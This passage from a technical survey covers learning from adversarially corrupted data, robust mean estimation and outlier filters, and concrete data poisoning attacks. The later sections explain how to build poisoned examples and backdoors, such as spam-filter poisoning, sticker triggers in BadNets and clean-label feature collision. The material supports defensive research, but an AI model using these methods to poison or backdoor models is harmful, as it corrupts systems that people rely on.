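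AND rules are harder. Angluin and Laird showed that a method for finding the best one could also solve vertex cover, and Kearns and Li found a similar link with set cover. In set cover, each set in a list has a weight, and the goal is to cover a collection of items using sets with the lowest total weight. An efficient learner that outputs AND rules and tolerates a malicious rate of ε/r would give a method for finding set covers with at most 2r times the lowest possible weight. The best method then known could exceed the lowest weight by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so a much smaller r would have been a breakthrough in a well-studied problem.

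The link also works in the other direction. Kearns and Li adapted the standard greedy method for set cover to learn AND rules. Each attribute that a rule requires excludes some negative examples, at the cost of rejecting some positive ones. Their algorithm keeps adding the attribute with the lowest cost per newly excluded negative example until it has excluded nearly all of them. For rules that use only s of the n attributes, it tolerates rates on the order of

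ε/(s·log((s·log n)/ε)).

This depends mainly on s and hardly at all on the number of irrelevant attributes.

For classes without a special method, Kearns and Li gave a conversion that makes any efficient learner somewhat tolerant. Suppose a learner needs m clean examples to reach an error of ε/8 at least half the time. If η is far below 1/m, a batch of m examples is usually clean, and the learner can simply ignore the problem. The conversion raises the tolerable rate to the order of (ln m)/m, provided η is also below about ε/8:

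1. Train the learner on many separate batches of m examples.
2. Test all the resulting rules on further examples from the same corrupted source.
3. Keep the rule with the fewest disagreements.

With m at 1,000 and η at (ln m)/m, or 0.69%, about one batch in 1,000 contains no corrupted example. A few thousand batches will very probably include a clean one that yields a good rule. The learner doesn't need to know which batch was clean, because it can use the test to choose a good rule. In this example, the method modestly raises the tolerable corruption rate from about 0.1% to 0.69%, while the limit for an ε of 10% is 9.1%. Algorithms that filter out corrupted points can do much better when the clean data are well behaved.

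### When choosing the victims matters

A learner that tolerates nasty noise also tolerates malicious noise at the same rate, because a nasty adversary can imitate a malicious one. Until recently, nobody had asked in general whether an efficient learner for malicious noise can be made to handle nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one.

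If it works for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Suppose an efficient algorithm has an error of at most τ under malicious noise at rate η. A nasty adversary deletes a share η of the examples and adds the same number of false ones. The examples that survive the deletion are correctly labelled, but they follow a different distribution from the original. The algorithm works for that distribution too, and from its point of view the added examples are ordinary malicious noise. Its error is therefore at most τ on the surviving share 1 − η. On the deleted share it could be wrong every time, so the total is at most

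τ(1 − η) + η.

This comes to 2η when τ is η/(1 − η), the best error for fixed rules, and to 3η/2 when τ is half that. Both match the best possible errors under nasty noise, and Blanc concluded that no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

The argument must still cover an adversary who sees the whole sample before acting. Blanc and colleagues handle this by collecting a much larger training set and running the algorithm on a random part of it, so the adversary can't tailor the corruption to the examples the algorithm will use. To supply the algorithm with n examples, their proof uses a training set whose size grows as n⁴, multiplied by further factors, which is more than a trillion examples for n = 1,000. Theorists call this efficient because the size is polynomial in n, but it is hardly practical.

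Even making a learner more reliable is difficult under nasty noise. With clean data, the usual method is to split the sample, hold one part back for testing, train on each of the others, and keep the rule that tests best. Blanc and colleagues showed that this method can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate the corruption across them. Their solution is to shuffle the data, train on every part, and classify each new case with a rule picked at random from the results. With this method, Kearns and Li's tolerance of order (log m)/m carries over to nasty noise.

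The equivalence fails when a learner has to handle only one known distribution, such as uniformly random inputs, because deletions then produce a distribution for which the algorithm has no guarantee. Blanc and colleagues proved that, for any factor r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

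Their construction hides a key in the data. The inputs fall into two groups:

- In the key group, the labels spell out a code word made of 0s and 1s, and many different inputs repeat each bit.
- In the value group, the labels come from a pseudorandom function. To anyone without the key, its outputs look like coin tosses. The key can be worked out from the code word, with a little guessing.

A malicious adversary can add false copies of a bit but can't remove the true ones. The learner knows the distribution, so it knows how many copies of each bit to expect. If 0 and 1 both appear that often, it marks the bit as unknown. It then uses an error-correcting code to narrow the code word down to a short list, and the value group to identify the right candidate. A nasty adversary can relabel the true copies, so that only the false value appears. The code words contain so few 1s that the adversary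 can turn all of them into 0s. Every code word then looks the same, and the learner can't recover the key.

This proof needs a cryptographic assumption because a learner with unlimited time could try every key. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Few people would doubt this assumption, since most modern cryptography depends on it. The result's practical relevance is less clear. Blanc and colleagues call the class artificial, and the noise rates in the proof are tiny. For r = 2, they are about 0.013% for malicious noise and 0.0015% for nasty noise. It is an open question whether any natural class behaves this way.

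The gap is at most a factor of two, even when the distribution is fixed, for a broad class of algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, which Blanc and colleagues call ICE algorithms. An ICE algorithm removes pairs of examples that have the same input but opposite labels until no such pair is left. Methods that use only correlations between the labels and functions of the input, as in much of Kearns's statistical query work, fit this description because a contradictory pair adds zero to every correlation.

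If an efficient algorithm that ignores contradictory examples (an ICE algorithm) tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c < 1/2, some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as many corruptions. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 50 examples. A malicious adversary can add 50 copies of the original examples with their labels flipped, which makes the algorithm discard both the copies and the originals, and then add the 50 false examples. The algorithm is left with the same training set in both cases, but the malicious adversary has used 100 corruptions.

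Blanc and colleagues used another class built around a hidden key to prove that the factor of two can't be improved if one-way functions exist. To reverse a bit in this class, a malicious adversary needs two false copies for each true one, one to cancel it and one to replace it, whereas a nasty adversary only has to relabel the true copy. An ICE algorithm also discards useful evidence, because a contradictory pair proves that the adversary inserted at least one of the two examples. The learner that succeeds under malicious noise in the construction with the arbitrarily large gap relies on this information.

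## Removing outliers with robust statistics

Deleting the examples that look wrong and learning from the rest works for obvious errors, such as an age of 400, but an adversary who knows the deletion rule will avoid obvious errors. How well deletion protects the learner therefore depends on how much harm false examples can do while looking normal. Statisticians have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly for estimating the average of a population from a corrupted sample, which is a simpler task than learning a classifier. A good method for estimating the average can also make classifier training robust.

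### One coordinate

In Huber's contamination model, each point comes from the genuine distribution X with probability 1 − η and from a distribution N of the adversary's choosing with probability η. The learner therefore sees samples from

(1 − η)X + ηN.

This adversary can only add points, without seeing the genuine ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mostly considers the stronger nasty-noise adversary, applied to unlabeled data.

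A single false point can move an average anywhere. If one of 1,000 recorded heights is a million centimetres too large, the average rises by ten metres, while the median moves by one place in the ordering at most. Even if 10% of the heights are false and all of them are enormous, the median only rises to the height that 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the genuine people fall below. On a bell curve that is 0.14 standard deviations too high, or about 1 cm for adult heights. No method can reduce the error much below the order of η, for the same reason as under malicious noise. (The median's indifference to extreme values also makes it useful for deterring exaggeration.)

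### Many coordinates

Suppose each record in a medical dataset holds 100 independent measurements, scaled so that genuine values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forger adds false records until they make up 10% of the data, and sets every measurement in them to 1. That value is unremarkable, since about one genuine measurement in six is higher. By Pythagoras, each false record also lies √100 = 10 from the centre, about as far as a typical genuine record.

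Taking the median of each of the 100 measurements separately gives an error of 0.14 in each, which together put the estimate 0.14 × √100 = 1.4 away from the true centre. In general, this error grows as η√d, where d is now the number of coordinates, not the VC dimension. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to all the points, can have an error of the same order. The Tukey median avoids this problem by considering every direction, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods proposed at the time seemed unusable even on a table with 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

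Two groups solved this problem independently. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, gave one whose error grows only as √log d. The table compares them for Gaussian data with η at 10%. The last two columns leave out constant factors, so only their growth can be compared with the first column's.

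| Coordinates | Separate medians | Lai and colleagues, η√log d | Diakonikolas and colleagues, η√log(1/η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

### Why a shifted mean inflates the variance

Each false medical record looks normal on its own, but they all deviate from the average in the same direction. Along the diagonal, where all 100 measurements rise together, genuine records have mean 0 and variance 1, while the false ones, which make up 10% of the dataset, all have the value 10. The variance of the whole dataset in that direction is therefore 0.9 + 0.09 × 100 = 9.9, and the excess over 1 reveals the forgery.

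Any corruption that moves the mean far must leave a trace like this. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a share η of false points must lie δ/η out on average. The mean of their squared distances is then at least (δ/η)², so they add at least

η × (δ/η)² = δ²/η

to the variance around the true centre. With η at 10%, a shift of 1 adds at least 10. It follows that if no direction has much excess variance, the ordinary average of the data must be nearly right. The analyst doesn't have to find every false point. Those scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from genuine ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

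An adversary who can also delete points can shift the mean slightly further. Deleting the most extreme genuine points in one direction lowers the variance there by about η·log(1/η), and he can then add false points until the variance returns to its original level. The fakes add variance of about δ²/η, so setting this equal to η·log(1/η) gives a shift of η√log(1/η), the error in the last column of the table. Diakonikolas and Kane report that no efficient statistical query algorithm can improve on this order of error against such an adversary. If he can only add points, efficient algorithms can reach an error of order η.

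### The filter algorithm

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues turns this argument into a procedure. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

1. Delete any point so far from the others that it can't plausibly be genuine.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its leading eigenvector is the direction of largest variance.
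3. If the variance in that direction is above 1 by no more than the order of η·log(1/η), return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff with far more points beyond it than a bell curve would allow, and delete those points.
5. Go back to step 2.

The cutoff has the form T + 3√(ηλ), where λ is the excess variance. The second term accounts for how far the false points have shifted the mean, from which the algorithm measures distance. The algorithm looks for a T at which the share of points beyond the cutoff is greater than 8e^(−T²/2) plus a small correction. In the medical data, λ is 8.9 and the second term is 2.8. With T at 4, the cutoff is 6.8 and the rule allows about 1% of the records to lie beyond it, but the false 10% all lie 9 away from the mean. One round deletes all of them and almost no genuine records.

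A cleverer forger would spread the false records over several directions and distances, so the filter would need more rounds. The filter may also delete some genuine points, but its cutoff ensures that most of the points it deletes are false. Each round therefore leaves a cleaner dataset, and the process must end. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required number of points grows as d/η², about the same as without corruption.

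Lai and colleagues designed an algorithm that doesn't rely on a single direction, because an attacker can use one direction as a decoy. The attacker puts equal numbers of false points at opposite ends of it, which inflates the variance there without moving the mean, and hides the real shift in another direction. After deleting very distant points, the algorithm divides the space into a half with larger variances and a half with smaller ones. The false points can't add much variance to every direction at once, so the ordinary mean is reliable in the half with smaller variances. The algorithm then divides the other half in the same way, and continues until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. With d dimensions, there are about log d divisions, and their errors combine by Pythagoras, so the error bound includes a factor of √log d. On a laptop, the method took a couple of seconds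 for 5,000 points with 500 coordinates.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a straightforward implementation of the filter often removed no outliers because its constants were too conservative. They tuned the cutoff until the filter removed roughly a fraction η of the data. In tests with 10% corruption and 100 to 400 coordinates, the tuned filter's error was almost the same as that of averaging only the genuine points. The errors of the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the number of coordinates.

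They also tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. When plotted along their two main directions of variation, these data resemble a map of Europe. Adding false points destroyed the resemblance, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and a method that uses only the spread of the data cannot distinguish a small genuine group from a few false points.

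### Halfspaces under malicious noise

Deleting points along high-variance directions began as a way to train classifiers. Klivans, Long and Servedio used it in 2009 to learn halfspaces under malicious noise, where the danger is that a group of false examples will all pull the boundary the same way. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) improved the result by combining a softer form of outlier removal with localisation.

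Localisation starts from a rough halfspace and concentrates on examples in a band around its boundary. Examples far outside the band barely help to choose between nearby halfspaces, because nearly all the candidates classify them alike, but a false example far out could strongly distort the choice. Within the band, the algorithm reduces the weight of examples that contribute to excess variance, fits a better halfspace to the reweighted data, and repeats the process in a narrower band. It tolerates noise rates close to the theoretical limit if the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution over any convex shape.

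A newer group of methods computes the weights only once. These methods also work for mixtures of log-concave clusters, provided a clear gap, or margin, separates the two classes. In 2025, Shen proved that one of them tolerates a constant noise rate regardless of how many coordinates the data have, but the constant is only 2^(−32), or about one false example in four billion. The required margin also grows as the target error shrinks, and an analyst can't make the data better separated to reach a lower target.

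Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces both problems to the kind of outlier check these methods use. Shen's method checks only variances. Suppose η is 1% and the genuine data include small clusters 10 standard deviations out on either side. If the adversary puts false examples in the same places, their variance stays within the check's limit, and a check that ignores labels can't separate them from the genuine examples nearby. Their combined pull on the boundary is of order √η, or 0.1, compared with η, or 0.01, for the same number of examples at an ordinary distance.

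Checking higher powers of the distances, up to 2t, reduces the pull to the order of η^(1 − 1/2t), but the running time grows steeply with t, and the tolerable noise rate still doesn't approach one half. These limits apply only to methods that set the weights once from such averages, not to repeated localisation. Li notes that in 2025 Klivans and others used an iterative filter to reach an error of 2η + ε for Gaussian inputs. This error is essentially the best a fixed rule can guarantee under nasty noise.

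### Filtering gradients during training

Most models learn by gradient descent. For each example, the gradient describes how a small change in the model's parameters would affect the loss. Training repeatedly averages these gradients and adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. A false example can influence the model only through its gradient, so the learner can protect the average gradient with the same tools that protect any other mean.

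The direct way is to replace the average at every step with a robust estimate. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, analysed this approach but found it wasteful, since a filtering step costs more than a gradient step and most filtering steps removed nothing. Their algorithm, Sever, filters only after training has settled:

1. Train the model in the usual way on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the learned parameters and subtract the average gradient.
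3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared distance along it.
4. If the scores are too large in total, delete examples with the highest scores and retrain. Otherwise, keep the model.

False examples need large gradients that point the same way to do much damage, and the scores detect this pattern. If genuine gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, Sever returns parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order σ√η, regardless of the number of coordinates. Convex losses have no misleading local minima, so the resulting model is close to the best one. For neural networks, the bound guarantees only that small adjustments to the parameters would no longer help much.

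In a test on the Enron email collection, a spam filter with 5,116 coordinates was trained on 4,137 messages. Its error was 3% without corruption. With 1% false messages, the worst attack on Sever raised the error to 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the worst attacks on other defences, which deleted examples with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients. An attacker can evade a loss-based rule because the model often fits a coordinated group of false examples better than it fits the genuine data.

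With 3% false messages, Sever's error reached 13.5%. Most of the 48 attacks did little harm, but in six of them the first round of filtering missed some false messages because the model classified them correctly, which made their gradients zero. Deleting the other false messages changed the model, and those that remained then increased its error. A third round of filtering brought the error below 7.5% for all six attacks. In a second test, on predicting the activity of drug molecules with 10% false data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without corruption.

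These results are more encouraging than the theory could predict, because its guarantee requires many more examples than coordinates, and the spam data had fewer examples than coordinates. But the experimenters knew the corruption rate and used it to decide how many examples to delete. A real defender would have to guess that rate.

The same problem comes up when many machines train a model together. Each machine computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients. One faulty or hostile machine can move the average anywhere by sending an enormous gradient. The server can use a robust mean instead, but this is difficult when gradients have many coordinates. With a million parameters and 10% hostile machines, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error of 140 times the standard deviation of a single coordinate. A filter needs more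 gradients than coordinates for its theoretical guarantees to hold. If only 100 machines report, some directions will have a huge variance by chance, and the filter can miss hostile gradients among them. Honest machines can also send different gradients because their users differ, and a filter may then discard those of an unusual group, as it discarded the Turkish records.

### How much damage survives outlier removal

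Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how much damage a new attack could do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a way to bound the damage from every possible attack on a simple defence. The attacker adds ηn false examples to n genuine ones. The defender deletes every example outside a permitted region and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

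The bound follows from two observations. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the genuine data can't exceed its total loss on genuine and false data together. And since training minimises this total, no other model θ has a lower one. An analyst can therefore pick any θ and assume that every false example is the worst one the defence permits. The average loss on genuine data is then at most

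(average loss of θ on genuine data) + η × (largest loss of θ on any permitted example).

To make the bound as tight as possible, the algorithm alternates between finding the worst permitted example and adjusting θ to reduce the loss on it. The examples it finds also form an actual attack, which shows how close the bound is to the true worst-case loss. The result assumes that the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, and that deleting outliers does not change the genuine data much.

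In the experiments, the defence deleted examples too far from the centre of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class centres. One version used the true centres, which a real defender wouldn't know, and the other estimated them from the corrupted data.

| Dataset | False examples added | Error without attack | Error after attack, true centres | Error after attack, estimated centres |
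|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |

For the two image datasets, the bounds with true centres were 7% and 10%, so no attack on that defence could have done much better. The film reviews were far easier to attack because they have 89,527 features, one for each word, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. A false review can therefore differ from real ones in many ways without leaving the permitted region.

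The last column is more worrying for a real defender. With enough false examples, the attacker shifts the estimated centres and so moves the permitted region where they want it. The image datasets were still safe with up to about 5% false examples. Robust estimates of the centres would be an obvious improvement, and this weakness partly motivated Sever.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers later designed attacks that get past several common outlier detectors. They also considered defenders who have some trusted data. A defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone, but collecting it may be too expensive, and an attacker who corrupts it can do particular harm.

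Neural networks are harder to protect because the attacker can make very small changes to many images. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested an outlier detector on altered images from CIFAR-10. Of the 500 images the detector deleted, 248 were altered, compared with the 200 that random deletion would have caught. Looking for high-variance directions in a network's internal features can work better against some backdoors.

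### What the clean data must look like

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the genuine data. Suppose 1% of an insurer's policies lead to a claim of one million dollars and the rest to none. The average is $10,000 per policy, but an adversary who replaces 1% of the records can erase every claim from the dataset. No algorithm could then recover the true average. Even without an adversary, a filter might mistake the genuine large claims for corruption.

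The best possible accuracy depends on how rare such extreme values are. The table gives errors in standard deviations, omitting constant factors. The middle two rows also assume that the learner knows how much the data vary in each direction.

| Assumption about genuine data | Order of the error | η = 10% | η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, and the adversary only adds points | η | 0.10 | 0.010 |
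| Extremes no more common than in a Gaussian | η√log(1/η) | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moments | η^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Bounded variance | √η | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Under the weakest assumption, the filter must instead delete points at random, with a higher probability for those further out, because no fixed cutoff reliably separates false points from genuine extremes. Most of the algorithms also require η as an input. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a learner without it can run the algorithm with a series of guesses for η and use further data to choose among the results, even if some of that data is also corrupt.

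No single estimate can be reliable when most of the data is false. If only 20% of the records are genuine, an adversary can invent four other populations of the same size and shape, each with a different centre, and no one can tell from the data which of the five is real. List-decodable learning therefore returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a share α of the data is genuine, the list needs about 1/α entries, or five in this example. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit this approach to very high corruption rates to Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, whose 2017 algorithm applies to convex learning problems in general. However, the algorithm has to solve a very large optimisation problem, and Sever notes that it is noticeably less accurate than ordinary training when the data are clean. Choosing from the list requires some trusted data, but far less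 than learning from scratch. A handful of records known to be genuine may be enough to pick out the right centre among five.

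## How attackers build poisoned examples

The theory above assumes adversaries with unlimited computing power, and its proofs only have to show that a damaging set of false examples exists. A real attacker has to find one, usually with limited knowledge of the system. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems by three properties. Its running example was an intrusion detection system, which learns to tell break-ins from normal network traffic.

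| Property | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker alters the training data. Exploratory: the attacker only probes or studies the trained system. |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one input or a few. Indiscriminate: any error of a general type will do. |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs pass as normal. Availability: the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable. |

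Data poisoning is a causative attack and can have any combination of the other properties. One of these, specificity, is a spectrum.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much effort a patient attacker needs against a simple detector. The detector accepts traffic that lies within a distance R of the average of its training data, and regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. To get a particular intrusion accepted, the attacker submits points at the edge of the permitted region, on the side nearest the intrusion. If the detector already holds n points, one more at the edge moves the average by R/(n + 1). Adding up these steps shows that shifting the average by D times R takes at least

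N(e^D − 1)

false points, where N is the number of genuine points at the start. With 1,000 genuine points, a shift of R takes at least 1,718 false ones, and a shift of 2R takes 6,389. Sending them all in one batch would not work, because none can lie further than R from the old average. The calculation favours the attacker, who knows the detector's exact state and faces no new genuine traffic.

### Poisoning a spam filter

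In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested a causative attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in each kind of mail. Before some smoothing, the score is

(share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

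It combines the scores of a message's most telling words and classifies the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

The attacker sent messages filled with ordinary words. The recipient correctly marked them as spam, and the filter then treated their words as signs of spam. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "quarterly" appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. After 100 attack messages containing the word, its spam score rises from 0.09 to 0.83. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.09 but only rises to 0.23, so the attack mostly affects rarer words.

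Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, to a spam filter's training set of 10,000. Each contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online newsgroup posts. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, enough to make most people turn it off. Using words from an English dictionary worked less well because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real mail.

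The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the data. With 2% of the messages, the attacker supplied 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail, or about 86% of the words in the training set.

A second version of the attack targeted one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker filled the spam with words likely to appear in the bid, such as company and product names. Guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets, in an experiment with only 20 targets. In a small test, a defence that measured each training message's effect on accuracy caught all the dictionary messages but could not identify those aimed at a single bid.

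### Optimising through the training step

It is easy to find the best attack on SpamBayes because each word's score is independent of the others. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word, and one who knows the target message needs only the words in it. In most other models, each training example can affect every prediction, so the attacker has to solve a two-level optimisation problem:

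choose P to maximise A(θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

D is the genuine data, P is the set of poisoned examples, L is the training loss and A measures the attacker's success. The attacker controls P, but the learner chooses the model θ\*, so the attacker has to predict how P will affect training. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) credits Mei and Zhu with stating the problem in this form in 2015. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already attacked a model this way in 2012, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

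Trying every possible poisoned example would mean retraining the model each time. Calculus offers a shortcut. At the trained model, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If a poisoned example x moves slightly, the model must move by just enough to keep the gradient at zero, which gives

dθ\*/dx = −H⁻¹G.

Here H describes how the gradient changes with the model, and G describes how it changes with the poisoned example x. The attacker can then multiply this by the effect of the model on A to see which way to move x.

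The simplest case is a learner that averages 99 genuine numbers and one false number. If the loss for each number is half the squared difference between it and the learner's estimate, H is 100 and G is −1, so raising the false number by 1 raises the average by 1/100, as expected.

Biggio and colleagues applied the same idea to support vector machines (SVMs), which find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Some training examples lie exactly on the edge of the margin, and the equations that keep them there determine how the boundary responds when the poisoned example moves. The attack copies a genuine example, flips its label, and then repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the loss on separate data, updating the trained model after each step. The steps must be small because the equations change whenever an example moves onto or off the edge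 of the margin.

In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, adding one poisoned image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping an image's label without changing the image raised the error much less. The poisoned images came to resemble the digit they were falsely labelled as. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened out.

These figures came from selected runs, and results varied widely because the training sets were small. The attacker also knew all the training data and chose the false label. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that trusted people often assign the labels, and that an attacker may be unable to make them mislabel an example.

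### General damage and backdoors

The SVM attack aimed for general damage, which measuring the model's accuracy can reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice. Khan and Abusager (2026) compared the two aims under the same conditions in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. To cause general damage, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. To plant a backdoor, they added a small white square to the corner of some images and labelled them all 0. The table shows the results when they altered 20% of the images.

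| Model | Accuracy without attack | After random label errors | After backdoor attack | Images with the square classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear SVM | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The last column covers only images of other digits. Altering 5% of the images worked almost as well, with success rates of at least 98.6%. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most resistant to label errors but learned the backdoor perfectly.

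Genuine images never contain the square, so correctly labelled images don't contradict the backdoor the way they contradict label errors in similar images. The model can learn that the square means 0 without getting worse at anything else.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in neural networks. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network, then checks its accuracy on private test data. The network in the main example sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The attacker added copies of training images, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note added to each sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits.

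The resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs, depending on the sticker's design. One made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign on which the researchers had stuck a yellow Post-it note. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. The worst design, a picture of a bomb, cut accuracy on speed limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a careful customer might have noticed.

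Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the later layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The sticker reduced the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points for a network with no backdoor.

### One mistake, with correct labels

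A person checking the training data would spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by using examples whose labels look correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* to make a network misclassify one chosen image, which the attacker could not alter.

One attack exploits transfer learning, in which a developer adapts someone else's trained network to a new task. Often the developer keeps most of the network fixed and trains only a new final layer. This layer classifies an image using only its features, a list of numbers that the rest of the network computes from the pixels. The attacker makes small changes to a picture of a dog until its features nearly match those of the target, such as a picture of a fish. People still see a dog and label it correctly. When the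 final layer learns to classify this image as a dog, its decision boundary shifts so that it classifies the fish as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 target images, adding one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones in each attack. Every attack succeeded, while average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The perfect score was partly due to the final layer having 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could always fit the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues noted that such a high rate isn't generally possible.

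The attack is much harder when training adjusts the whole network. The earlier layers then learn to distinguish the poisoned image from the target, so the two no longer have similar features. To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned images made from different originals and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the attacker wanted the network to classify it as a dog. Unusual targets were easier to attack. The success rate was 70% for the airplanes the network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% for random ones.

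### Later comparisons

Researchers had tested these attacks under different conditions, so their success rates were hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several of the original experiments, then ran the attacks under the same conditions. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images and change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the transfer columns, training adjusted only the final layer.

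| Attack | Original set-up | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (the dog and fish method) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

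The polytope attacks surround the target's features with those of several poisoned images, instead of making each image's features match the target's. Witches' Brew, which is designed for training from scratch, alters images so that learning from them changes the network in the same direction as learning the mistake the attacker wants. This approximates the two-level problem without running full training for every candidate.

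The two backdoor methods in the table use correct labels, whereas *BadNets* uses false ones. The clean-label version makes the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the network learns to rely on the trigger. The hidden-trigger version keeps the trigger out of the training images and imitates its features instead. The poor results of these two methods therefore don't show that backdoors with false labels are weak, and Khan and Abusager's results suggest that such backdoors remain very effective in simple models.

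Several of the original experiments tested attacks under favourable conditions. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added random crops and flips, which are standard in image training, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. Some supposedly clean images were also badly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable. Changing the size of the training set while keeping 1% of its images poisoned affected the attacks differently, so the corruption rate alone is a poor measure of an attacker's strength.

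Success rates also vary widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested the method behind Witches' Brew on 100 airplane images, trying to turn each into every other class. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Images that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. For some classes, the success rate on these images was as low as 47%, compared with 94% for images that the networks often got wrong.

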